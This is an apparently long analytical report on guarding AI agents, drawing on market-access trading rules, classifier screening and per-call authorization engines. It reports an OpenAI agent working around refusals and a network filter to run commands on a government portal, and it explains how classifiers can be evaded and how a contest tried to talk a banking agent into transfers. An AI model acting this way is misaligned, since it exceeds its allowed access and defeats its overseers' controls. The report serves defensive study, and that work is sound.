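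A list of approved destinations would have preserved live access, but it probably wouldn't have stopped this agent. Any sensible list would include the Medicare portal, because it is an official source for the sort of figures the model was looking for. OpenAI's agents also fetched some of the Institute's statistics through third-party browsing and download services, and a filter that compares only destinations would have registered the service instead of the website behind it.

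The check has to examine the agent's requests to tell proper from improper use of one website. A rule could let the agent load pages and submit searches, and block anything that looks like an instruction to the server. Blocking every harmful instruction is hard, because those sent to the Medicare portal came through the same public interface as ordinary queries.

A simpler rule, based on the agent's history, would bar it from trying another way into a site that has refused a request. A monitor can enforce this rule, and it closely fits Albanese's description of the incident. But it would also produce many false rejections, because websites refuse requests for ordinary reasons, such as an expired link or too many visits in a minute, and an agent that gave up every time would fail at many harmless tasks. OpenAI could instead suspend a run after several refusals for a person to review. With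 billions of runs, though, suspending even one in a million would mean thousands of reviews.

Each of these rules also needs a mechanism that the agent can't get around. OpenAI disclosed that an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The filter was an inline control, but an incomplete one. In Anderson's terms, it was either not always invoked or not tamper-proof.

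OpenAI stopped that run. It then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), linked the pause instead to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites, and both explanations may be right. A pause is the least selective inline control a developer has, since it blocks every action, and OpenAI probably could not sustain one for long and stay in business.

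### Checks that the portal could have run

Services Australia had a more ordinary option, authorization, in which a web server checks each request against what an anonymous visitor may do and refuses anything else. This works whether the visitor is a person, a simple script or an agent. A visitor with no account could get the Medicare portal's server to run commands, so the check was either missing or could be bypassed.

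In the same month, OpenAI's agents also tried to bypass access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. This one case can't show that those controls would hold against a more capable model. The controls protected only the Institute, and the agent went on to the Medicare portal with the same question, so the overall result depended on the weaker of the two sites.

Authorization is also only as good as the permissions it enforces. The Victorian reporting system may have worked as its administrators configured it, because the agents presented a working key. If the key should never have been exposed, or gave too much access, then the system correctly enforced the wrong permissions. Anderson gave this caveat about the reference monitor. An agent that tries every key it finds will discover such mistakes sooner than most human visitors.

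Information Age describes the Medicare portal as a dated legacy system, which suggests why its defences were weak. Agencies tend to spend their security budgets on systems that hold sensitive data, and a website of aggregate statistics is a reasonable place to spend less. That choice was easier to defend when intruders needed a motive to target a site, but this agent was using the portal only to answer a question about skin medicines.

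### Governing one's own agents and receiving someone else's

Even an excellent policy for Services Australia's own AI agents would have made no difference, because such a policy covers only the agents that an organization deploys. The operator of generator 4 controls its agent's credentials and software, but Services Australia had no such control over an outside agent that reached it as a series of web requests.

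Kaptein and colleagues base a policy decision on four inputs: the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it is about to take, and the state of the organization, in this case the one receiving the requests. OpenAI knew the first three, or could have. It had no reliable knowledge of the fourth, including which files Services Australia regarded as private, and the portal's refusals were the best available clue. Services Australia knew what was private and received each request, but it had no access to the agent's instructions or to its earlier attempt at the Institute. Either organization could have stopped the access with what it had, but neither could have evaluated the full policy alone.

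One proposal is to make agents identify themselves to websites so that sites can apply stricter rules to them. This would help with well-behaved agents, but an agent that goes through a third-party download service arrives under that service's name, and an agent that is already working around refusals can't be relied on to identify itself. A public-facing operator therefore has to check the authorization of every request as if it might come from a capable intruder, and leave control of the agent's conduct to the agent's developer.

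Australia now intends to put more of that duty on developers. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the breach, including mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. It is also considering requiring developers to keep safety controls in place at every stage of a model's development, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Such a rule would cover models like this one, which was still in development when it reached the portal. The review also proposed considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent such harm. HeadTopics reports that the agent's access broke no current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

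Legislation is due in 2027. The government has meanwhile permanently shut down the portal and is moving its public data to a newer, better-protected site, according to 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*.

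## Stock-market rules that moved checks before the trade

Services Australia could not tell whose agent was sending it requests. US stock exchanges have less of this problem because every order reaches them under the identifier of a broker-dealer, a firm that trades for customers or for itself, and that firm is legally responsible for the order. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, built on this arrangement with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange or a private trading venue.

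### Why review after the trade was too slow

By 2009 many brokers let customers such as hedge funds trade under the broker's own identifier. Under "sponsored access", the customer's orders went straight to the exchange without passing through the broker's systems. Some brokers applied no filter and accepted the customer's assurance that it had its own controls, a practice known as naked access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, which adopted the rule, cited an estimate that naked access made up 38 per cent of daily US stock volume. Lime Brokerage, a firm that supported regulation, mentioned estimates from 10 to 38 per cent.

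The SEC gave the example of a trading program that can place 1,000 orders a second. If it malfunctions and repeats an order for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes, it has placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million. In the exposure formula from the power-grid example, L is only two minutes, but r is so large that even very quick detection comes too late. Smaller accidents had already happened. In September 2008, erroneous orders from a single firm briefly drove Google's share price down by as much as 93 per cent.

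Brokers had to start complying in July 2011, less than 18 months after the SEC published its proposal in January 2010. The equivalent period for NERC's revised standard on configuration changes is more than twelve years. The SEC had an easier job, since it expected 95 per cent of the affected firms to need only upgrades to existing controls.

### What a broker must check

The first checks are financial. A broker sets a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and its systems must reject any order that would exceed either. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because the price or size is implausible or the order seems to duplicate another.

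The broker must also block orders that would break existing law, such as an order in a stock the customer is barred from trading or one that violates a trading halt. Only people and accounts the broker has approved may use its trading systems.

Goldman Sachs suggested counting only completed trades towards the credit limit. The SEC refused because a fast program can have many orders outstanding before the first trade is reported. But some trading strategies cancel most of their orders, so counting every order in full would block much harmless trading. The SEC therefore let brokers discount open orders by the likelihood of execution, provided they keep checking that their estimates are accurate. Discounting can let some unsafe orders through, but it blocks fewer harmless ones.

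A limit is also harder to apply when orders leave by several routes. Suppose a customer has a total limit of $1 million and trades on five exchanges, with a separate check at each. The broker may give each check a limit of $200,000, but it may not raise one of them because the customer has left another unused. This keeps the customer within the $1 million total even though the checks don't share information. But the customer can't place a $300,000 order on one exchange, even when the other four are idle.

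Surveillance for fraud and manipulation still happens after the trade. It often depends on a pattern of trades or on the trader's intent, and a single order reveals little about either. The rule requires that surveillance staff receive a report of each trade immediately, but they may take as long as they need to investigate.

### Who controls the check, and why the CEO still signs

The checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may buy software from an outside company and even run it on that company's premises, but only the broker may adjust the limits, and the broker's staff must be able to monitor the checks in real time. The outside company must also be independent of the customer whose orders it checks. Fund managers objected that a customer's own technology could be just as good. The SEC replied that customers would then in effect be policing themselves.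 A customer may add stricter limits of its own, but the broker can't rely on them.

The one exception applies when the customer is itself a registered broker and knows the final investor better. The first broker may then hand over some of the legal checks by written contract, but not the credit and capital limits. It remains responsible for the result and must review the other firm's performance.

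The rule also requires some auditing after the fact. At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, states in its *Market Access Rule* guidance that this certificate is based on periodic testing of the controls. Several firms told the SEC that the certificate was a burden, or that a compliance officer could sign it. The SEC insisted on the chief executive because it wanted the most senior manager to answer for controls that might have become outdated as markets and firms changed.

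The SEC estimated that the checks would cost each firm an average of about $51,000 to set up and $47,300 a year to maintain, with set-up costs of about $70 million across all 1,375 affected firms. One of those firms later lost more than six times that total because of a single morning's trading. Many firms thought the per-firm estimate was too low, and one estimated $500,000 to $1 million a year for the technology alone. The SEC also accepted that the checks would slow orders and might reduce trading, but did not estimate by how much.

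### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its router, the program that sent orders to the exchanges, took each "parent" order and issued smaller "child" orders until it had bought or sold the full amount. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces what went wrong to an old function called Power Peg.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg's child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. The new code was supposed to replace the old code on all eight servers, but a technician missed one, and Knight had no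 procedure for a second person to check the work.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. The emails named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

After the opening, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without a working counter, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. The router sent millions of child orders from 212 parent orders in about 45 minutes. They resulted in over 4 million trades covering 397 million shares, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. The trades averaged 100 shares each, and hardly any would have looked strange by itself.

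Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in another 74 that it had sold without owning. These positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute over the 45 minutes, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million on them. The often repeated figure of a loss of $10 million a minute is misleading because it divides the whole loss by 45 minutes, and the SEC does not say that Knight lost it all in that time.

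### The missing check at Knight

The market access rule had been in force for a year, and Knight had inline checks against mistaken orders in its customer interface, its order management system and its system for matching orders internally. These checks all ran before orders reached the router. They correctly passed the 212 parent orders, which were genuine, and the error arose afterwards.

The router itself had a price cap that rejected child orders priced too far from the market. The cap did not cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 were such orders.

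The SEC pointed to a simple missing control, a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. For a parent order of Q shares, such a check could allow a new child order of q shares only if

E + O + q ≤ Q

where E is the number of shares already traded for that parent and O is the number in child orders still open. With a parent order for 500 shares, 400 traded and 100 open, the check would refuse every further child order. It needs no information about Power Peg or the missed server. It does need to run outside the router, because Knight's original counter was part of the program it was supposed to restrain, and a change to that program disabled it. Tamper-proofing, one of Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor, is meant to prevent exactly this.

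A capital limit would have been a useful second barrier. Many of the unwanted trades accumulated in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. At that morning's average rate, the position grew by $2 million in about a second. Even a much looser automatic firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds. The loss by then would have been about $7 million, assuming it grew in proportion to the position.

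Knight relied on people watching a screen instead. Senior staff saw the position growing at the opening, but the monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Staff also had no written guidance on when to disconnect the router. While looking for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and Power Peg then started on those too.

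Knight's compliance staff had missed all this in their yearly review. They listed the firm's controls and largely confirmed that the controls worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. They had a recent warning from October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices in the live market. That mistake cost nearly $7.5 million, and Knight fixed only that particular problem. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, when the rule required him to certify that the controls did comply. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

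### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup in London made a simpler mistake. The trader meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares but typed the figure into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

Two regulators investigated, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority, follows the order through Citigroup's systems:

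| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Sale the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | $248 billion |
| Passed after the trader overrode the warnings | $196 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm after seven more orders were blocked | $189 billion |
| Suspended by further controls during trading | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

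An individual trader can't override a hard block but can dismiss a soft block, which is only a warning. The order set off 711 alerts, 65 of them hard blocks, and the system listed both kinds together in a window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader dismissed all the soft blocks without scrolling down, which the system allowed. A final window then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

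Citigroup's controls kept 57 per cent of the order from reaching the algorithm, but the $189 billion that got through was still more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell. When a mistake can be any size, the share of it that a check stops is a poor measure of safety.

The hard blocks applied to individual stocks, with a limit of $2 billion each, and the average order in the basket was worth only about $1.3 billion. No hard block applied to the basket's total value. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large banks and investment firms, notes that Citigroup's New York desk had such a block and that it would have stopped the entire order. Knight's error was similar in that the harm came from the total, while the main limits applied to single orders.

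The damage was limited largely because the algorithm sold slowly, splitting the order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. This gave other controls time to suspend 242 of the orders and gave the trader about 14 minutes to notice and cancel. Orders worth roughly $26 billion were still active at that point. Even so, Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of continental European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes.

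Staff should have noticed sooner. The team monitoring the algorithm was on leave, and its replacements did not act on 284 alerts. Another team's filter removed all but eight of the alerts it should have received, and that team emailed a colleague 20 minutes after the trader cancelled. The limit on the rate of selling probably helped more than either team, because it gave the one person who did notice time to act.

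Citigroup's internal auditors had been reporting weak trading controls since 2018, and the PRA had repeatedly raised the same subject. Citigroup fixed most of the problems they found, but it had not installed the missing block by May 2022. It had also raised the threshold of an important control during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic, and had not reviewed it since. The two regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total.

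### Applying the lessons to AI agents

The closest match to the stock-market case is an agent that takes many small actions through one enforcement point. If that point holds the only credentials for a group of generators, it works much like a broker's last check before the exchange. The operator can limit the total change across all the generators as well as each command, counting both pending and completed commands. If the agent works through several enforcement points with no shared record, the operator can divide the total limit among them, as in the SEC's example of five exchanges.

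Agent software can also have soft blocks like Citigroup's. A tool might return a warning and then accept the same call if the agent repeats it with a parameter that means "confirmed". To finish its task, a model may well override the warning as readily as the trader did. A confirmation is a better safeguard if it has to come from someone other than the agent.

The comparison is weaker for agents with varied tools. A broker's orders mostly come in a few standard forms, while an agent that can browse the web, send email and run code can affect outside systems in many different ways.

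Limits are also much harder to write for AI agents. A broker can add up nearly all its orders in money, compare the total with a limit, and check each order against the current market price. Deleting a file, changing a patient's prescription and opening a valve have no common unit, and there is no equivalent of a market price to check a valve setting against. Engineers can set numerical limits for megawatts or pressure, but many harmful actions by an agent would be ordinary in size and wrong only in context.

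Mistakes are also easier to reverse in a market. Exchanges can cancel clearly erroneous trades, as they did in January 2010 after shares of the chip company Rambus fell suddenly, but nobody can undo a blackout. False rejections usually do less harm too, since a customer whose order is refused typically loses a trade, whereas a hospital agent whose request is refused may leave a patient waiting for medicine.

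Existing trading rules already seem to cover agents. The US rule covers market access however the trader reached the decision, so an order from a language model would have to pass the same credit limit as one from a person. The SEC also expected only a broker's own staff to change the limits, so letting an agent adjust its own would be hard to justify. In the UK, the FCA uses a definition of algorithmic trading that would include an agent choosing trades by itself, since it covers trading where a computer decides such things as whether, when and at what price to place an order, with little or no human involvement.

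These rules were written for orders, though, so they would not catch an agent that did harm by giving a customer bad advice or moving money between bank accounts. An agent could also manipulate a share price through many small trades while staying within every limit on price, size and credit, and the broker would have to rely on surveillance after the trades to detect it.

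## Screening model output with a second model

Many of the rules an operator cares about have no number in them, unlike a broker's credit limit. Suppose a maintenance log contains the note "line 7 crew running late, keep it dead till they ring", and an agent proposes to switch line 7 back on. The command looks like any other switching command, so a fixed rule would block it only if somebody had also recorded the crew's work in a field that the rule checks. A second language model that receives both the note and the command may well recognize the conflict.

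A second model may also catch problems that nobody listed in advance. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that restricting what agents can do, instead of monitoring them, only works if someone has predicted the failure. That is a good reason to try a second model, though its value depends on how often its verdicts are right.

### How a classifier stops a response

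The second model is usually a classifier, which assigns text to a category such as "allowed" or "harmful". It runs while the main model is still producing its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another estimates, after each token of the response, the probability that the complete response will be harmful. When the estimate passes a threshold, the system ends the response.

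The training starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted topics. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts purifying certain chemicals. A language model writes sample conversations on each topic, software translates and rewords them, and the developers train the classifiers on the results.

This can work for an agent because a tool call has no effect until the model has finished writing it and the surrounding software runs it. Ending the response before the call is complete prevents the action, although earlier calls in the run have already taken effect. The software also has to end the response as soon as the classifier flags it. In one of Anthropic's tests, an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a response. A command to set generator 4 to 150 megawatts would probably take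 fewer than 50 tokens.

### From policy documents to a classifier

Somebody still has to write the rules. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, automated much of this work at the data-storage company Pure Storage. They started from documents that software teams write anyway, such as product requirements, technical designs and code:

1. A language model copies out each sentence that sets a security rule. It sorts the rules into four groups: inputs to accept, inputs to reject, outputs to allow and outputs to forbid. Another model checks the result.
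2. The model searches the same documents for examples of each rule, without inventing any. The rules and examples form a "policy tree", in which each rule keeps the exact sentence it came from so that a reviewer can trace it.
3. Software turns the tree into two prompts, one for screening inputs and one for screening outputs. Each prompt tells a language model to act as a compliance analyst and return a verdict with a one-sentence reason.
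4. Security engineers approve the prompts, edit them, or reject them and have the source documents corrected.

Each verdict then leads to a fixed action. In the paper's human-resources example, the system allows "Update my address on Workday" and blocks "My address is 21 Victoria St", which contains personal data. If a message tells the model to ignore its rules, the system raises an alert. The system allows "Send to sample@gmail.com", presumably because the address is a placeholder, even though the rules list email addresses as personal data. A language model can make such exceptions, but it can also make them when it shouldn't.

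Kholkar and Ahuja tested the method on two of the company's applications, one for human resources and one for a security operations centre, where staff watch for cyberattacks. Security engineers wrote reference policies for comparison. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3 per cent of the reference rules for human resources and 19.4 per cent for security operations. In both applications it scored zero at identifying rules about which inputs to reject, and an inline check can hardly work without those rules.

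They then tested the finished prompts on 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each application, including some deliberate attacks. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

| Model | HR inputs | HR outputs | Security inputs | Security outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73 | 71 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66 | 59 | 66 | 61 |
| Gemma-1B | 40 | 32 | 42 | 41 |

Tossing a coin would score about 50. With only 100 cases, a score of 73 could easily be nine points too high or too low. Kholkar and Ahuja accept that the results are imperfect but argue that the classifier is useful as a first line of defence, with people reviewing doubtful cases. This is reasonable for an HR assistant, but 73 per cent accuracy is too low to rely on for protecting the crew on line 7.

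These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The weakness in the human review may last longer, because a reviewer who easily spots a wrong rule in a draft can still overlook a missing one unless they return to the source documents. The engineers saved time by deploying both policies after minimal changes, but checking the sources takes much of the time the method is meant to save.

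### What screening costs

Anthropic has published the best measurements of how much screening increases refusals and computation. Its first prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary Claude traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to screen for chemical weapons content. It blocked 95 per cent of a new set of attempts to get around the safeguards, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. It also refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations and increased the computation needed for each response by 23.7 per cent.

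That cost is now out of date. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, screen all traffic with a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the main model already computes as it writes. If the vector x holds those numbers for one token, the probe's score is

z = w · x + b

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The system averages the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. If the average passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the prompt and response together, and the system combines the two scores:

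final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because an alarm only leads to a closer check. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system refused 0.05 per cent of queries. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, including a version of the 2025 one:

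| Design | Added computing, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attack queries | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

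The saving in computing is large and convincing, but the other improvements are less certain. Anthropic advertises an 87 per cent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. In this comparison, however, the older design's refusal rate was only 0.073 per cent, so the drop is closer to a third. The last two attack rates are based on five weaknesses and one weakness, too few to show which design is stronger.

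An operator may not be able to achieve the 1 per cent overhead for its own rules, because a probe needs access to the main model's internal numbers. A company that rents a model over the internet usually sees only the text. It could use the third design, which would add roughly 7 per cent if the older design still adds about 24. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend concentrating the heaviest monitoring on the riskiest agents, which would reduce the overhead further.

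Screening can also require storing sensitive text. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's plan to let business customers keep the data used to detect misuse in cloud systems they control. The company designed the service with more than 100 customers, including some in health care, finance and telecommunications.

### A day of 100,000 actions

Even a small error rate can produce many errors when nearly all actions are harmless. In an example with invented rates, an operator's agents attempt 100,000 actions a day, and 0.1 per cent of them break a rule. A classifier that detects 95 per cent of the breaches and wrongly stops 0.5 per cent of permissible actions would catch 95 breaches a day and stop about 500 permissible actions.

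| | Total | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in breach | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Permissible actions | 99,900 | about 500 | about 99,400 |

So about five out of six stopped actions are harmless. If p is the share of actions in breach, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of stopped actions that really are breaches is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

which is 16 per cent here. If the agents improve and only 0.01 per cent of their actions are in breach, it falls below 2 per cent. Staff who review the stopped actions would then find almost nothing wrong, and might start approving them without much thought.

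Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.05 per cent would leave about 50 false alarms a day, and roughly two thirds of the stopped actions would be real breaches. Anthropic's system refuses about 0.05 per cent of queries, but it looks for a few rare topics in a huge range of conversations. An operator's classifier would have to separate good switching commands from bad ones that look very similar, which is probably harder.

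The five misses a day add up to about 1,800 unsafe approvals a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the worst of them are, and the same is true of the few breaches that a weekly review of generator 4 would leave.

The example also shows why a single accuracy figure is not enough. Anthropic reports that a classifier it built with US government laboratories for conversations about nuclear weapons was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests. In the example, a classifier this accurate would stop about 4,000 harmless actions a day if all its errors were false alarms, but might stop none if they were all misses.

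### Why a classifier gives no guarantee

The rule that generator 4 must stay below 200 megawatts is deterministic, so engineers can work out in advance whether any number will pass. A classifier is too large for the exhaustive testing that Anderson required. Engineers can measure how often it was right on a sample, but they can't derive what it will do with the next request.

The measured rate may not hold for a different mix of requests. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals on harmless chemistry questions than on general traffic. A water company that often asks about chlorine would presumably have more harmless questions refused than the average customer.

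Setting the threshold means trading missed threats against false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. It made this margin much larger than before for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic expected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions to switch to a weaker model as a result, but an immunologist soon complained that standard cancer terminology was enough to trigger the switch.

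Identical requests can also get different verdicts. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" caused a switch from Fable 5 to the weaker model, but soon afterwards the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier in between. Verdicts can also vary because a language model chooses its words partly at random, or because the earlier conversation was different. Removing the randomness would make a classifier more consistent, but it could then make the same mistake every time.

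An agent that rewords a refused request gets another chance to get past the screening model. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, but an operator should still limit retries.

People can also mislead a classifier on purpose. Attackers got past Anthropic's older design by splitting up requests or having the model answer in coded language. A classifier that reads the prompt and response together is harder to mislead this way, and adding a probe helps because its mistakes overlap less with those of a separate classifier. But Cunningham and colleagues write that "no defenses are perfectly robust". For an agent, the misleading text could arrive in a maintenance ticket or web page that both the agent and the classifier read.

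### How quickly the rules can change

Update latency can be very short for a prompt-based classifier, as in Policy-as-Prompt. If the operator bans switching during storms, an engineer can add a sentence to the prompt and deploy it the same afternoon. The new sentence may change verdicts on unrelated requests, so the engineer should rerun a set of test cases before deploying it. Kholkar and Ahuja leave automatic tests of this kind to future work.

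Updating a classifier takes longer when developers have to retrain it. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic needed about two weeks to train and release a new classifier. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags harmless coding work more often.

Anthropic had also launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the correction. Staff rewrote the constitution, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In testing, the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model fell by about 85 per cent. The correction took several weeks, which is fast by the standards of NERC or the SEC, but a hospital would have had to manage without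 answers to the blocked questions in the meantime.

### When the vendor's classifier interrupts an agent

An operator that rents a model may get the vendor's classifiers even if it doesn't want them. Anthropic's classifiers cover the vendor's own concerns, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and don't account for the operator's switching rules. They check everything the model reads, including files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A grid agent that opened a report on malware during an incident might trigger a classifier.

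In Anthropic's own apps, some flagged requests go automatically to a less capable model. Companies that connect their own software have to set up this fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns HTTP status code 200, which normally means success, along with a reason for stopping. A program that checks only the status code could record the task as done. With the fallback in place, a different model may finish the task, so the action log needs to record which model chose each action.

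The operator would still need separate protection for line 7. The safest course is to require crews to register their work in a field that a fixed rule checks before any switching command runs. A classifier can then search the free-text notes for crews that someone forgot to register. The fixed rule can't detect these crews, so the classifier helps even though it will miss some of them.

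## Authorizing each tool call before it runs

The fixed rule that protects the crew on line 7 works only if software applies it to every switching command. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a specification for such software that anyone may implement. APort Technologies, the company Uchibeke founded, develops the reference version. The software compares the details of each call with written limits, without using a language model, so the same call under the same limits always gets the same answer.

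### How the Open Agent Passport decides

A passport is a small file that identifies an agent, lists its capabilities (the kinds of action it may take) and sets limits such as a maximum payment. A registry signs the file cryptographically, which makes later changes detectable. Separate rule sets define when to refuse a call. APort has published 21 of them, covering payments, file access, software releases and similar office and coding work. None covers industrial equipment, so a grid operator would have to write its own.

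The framework, which is the software that runs the model's tool calls, pauses each call and waits for a decision. The policy engine goes through these steps in order:

1. Deny the call if the passport is not active, for example because the operator has suspended it.
2. Deny it if the passport does not list the capability the call needs.
3. Look up the rule set for that capability, and deny the call if there is none.
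4. Deny it if the passport's assurance level is too low. This level reflects how thoroughly the registry has verified who is behind the agent, from an email address up to bank statements.
5. Test each rule in the set, and deny the call if any condition for refusal is true.
6. Escalate the call to a person if the passport requires approval.
7. Otherwise, allow it.

The engine signs a record of every decision and the reason for it. After a refusal, the agent also receives the reason and can pass it on to the user.

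Suppose a water company's billing agent may issue refunds in US dollars, up to $5,000, for a duplicate payment or a meter error. These rules follow Uchibeke's sample rule set for refunds.

| Check | $180 for a duplicate payment | $7,200 for a meter error |
|---|---|---|
| Passport active | Yes | Yes |
| Refunds among the agent's capabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Rule set found | Yes | Yes |
| Assurance level high enough | Yes | Yes |
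| Amount within the limit | Yes | No |
| Currency and reason on the permitted lists | Yes | Not reached |
| Approval required | No | Not reached |
| Decision | Allow | Deny, limit exceeded |

The larger refund may be genuine, since a faulty meter can overcharge a factory for years. But the algorithm cannot send it to a manager, because it checks the limit first and only calls that pass every rule reach the approval step. The reference version does not yet include that step, so operators who want human approval have to build it into their own applications.

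### Five properties and three assumptions

Uchibeke claims five properties for the algorithm:

- **Determinism:** identical inputs always produce the same decision.
- **Completeness:** every valid request gets a decision.
- **Fail-closed:** an invalid passport or a missing rule set leads to a denial.
- **Non-bypassability:** a call cannot run unless the engine has allowed it.
- **Auditability:** every decision produces a signed record.

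The guarantees of per-call authorization hold only if the framework sends every call to the policy engine, the engine runs as specified, and nobody has compromised the signing keys.

The engine's determinism and completeness follow fairly directly from its design. Its rules contain only comparisons and list lookups, with no loops or random choices, so it always finishes and is predictable, unlike a second model acting as judge.

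Non-bypassability is a weaker claim because it largely restates the first assumption. Anderson required that a reference monitor always be invoked, but here the framework decides whether to invoke it, so an intruder who controls the framework can skip the check. Uchibeke acknowledges this, calling the result a proposition that depends on trust in the platform. Hardware that lets outsiders verify which software is running could reduce the need for that trust, but the reference version does not use it.

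The engine returns its decision about 9 milliseconds before it finishes storing the log entry, so a crash in between could presumably leave an action without a stored record. Operators can disable the fail-closed behavior during development, and a hospital may not be able to accept having every tool call refused whenever the engine is down.

None of the five properties covers whether a permitted action is a good idea. For example, a $180 refund to the wrong customer satisfies every rule in the table.

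### What the contest tested

APort runs a public contest called Vault, in which players try to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. By March 2026, it had recorded 1,151 sessions and 4,437 authorization decisions, 2,419 of them refusals.

The easiest and hardest of the five tiers differ mainly in their policies. Under the permissive policy, players succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts, or 74.6 per cent. The model declined to request a transfer in 202 attempts, and the engine stopped only 5 of the 586 calls that reached it. Seven of the successes came before APort had fully connected the engine. Under the restrictive policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and the $5,000 prize is unclaimed.

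How impressive this result is depends on what the restrictive policy allowed. Uchibeke says in one place that it grants no capabilities and has a limit of $0, and in another that it permits transfers to listed recipients. The first description fits better with the most common reason for refusal across the contest, which was a missing capability. If the agent had no permission to transfer money at all, no argument could have succeeded, and the result is weak evidence of how well a policy separates good transfers from bad ones. It does suggest that the check ran every time, because players who could usually persuade the model never got past the engine. But they mostly relied on persuasion, which an engine that ignores conversation is best equipped to resist.

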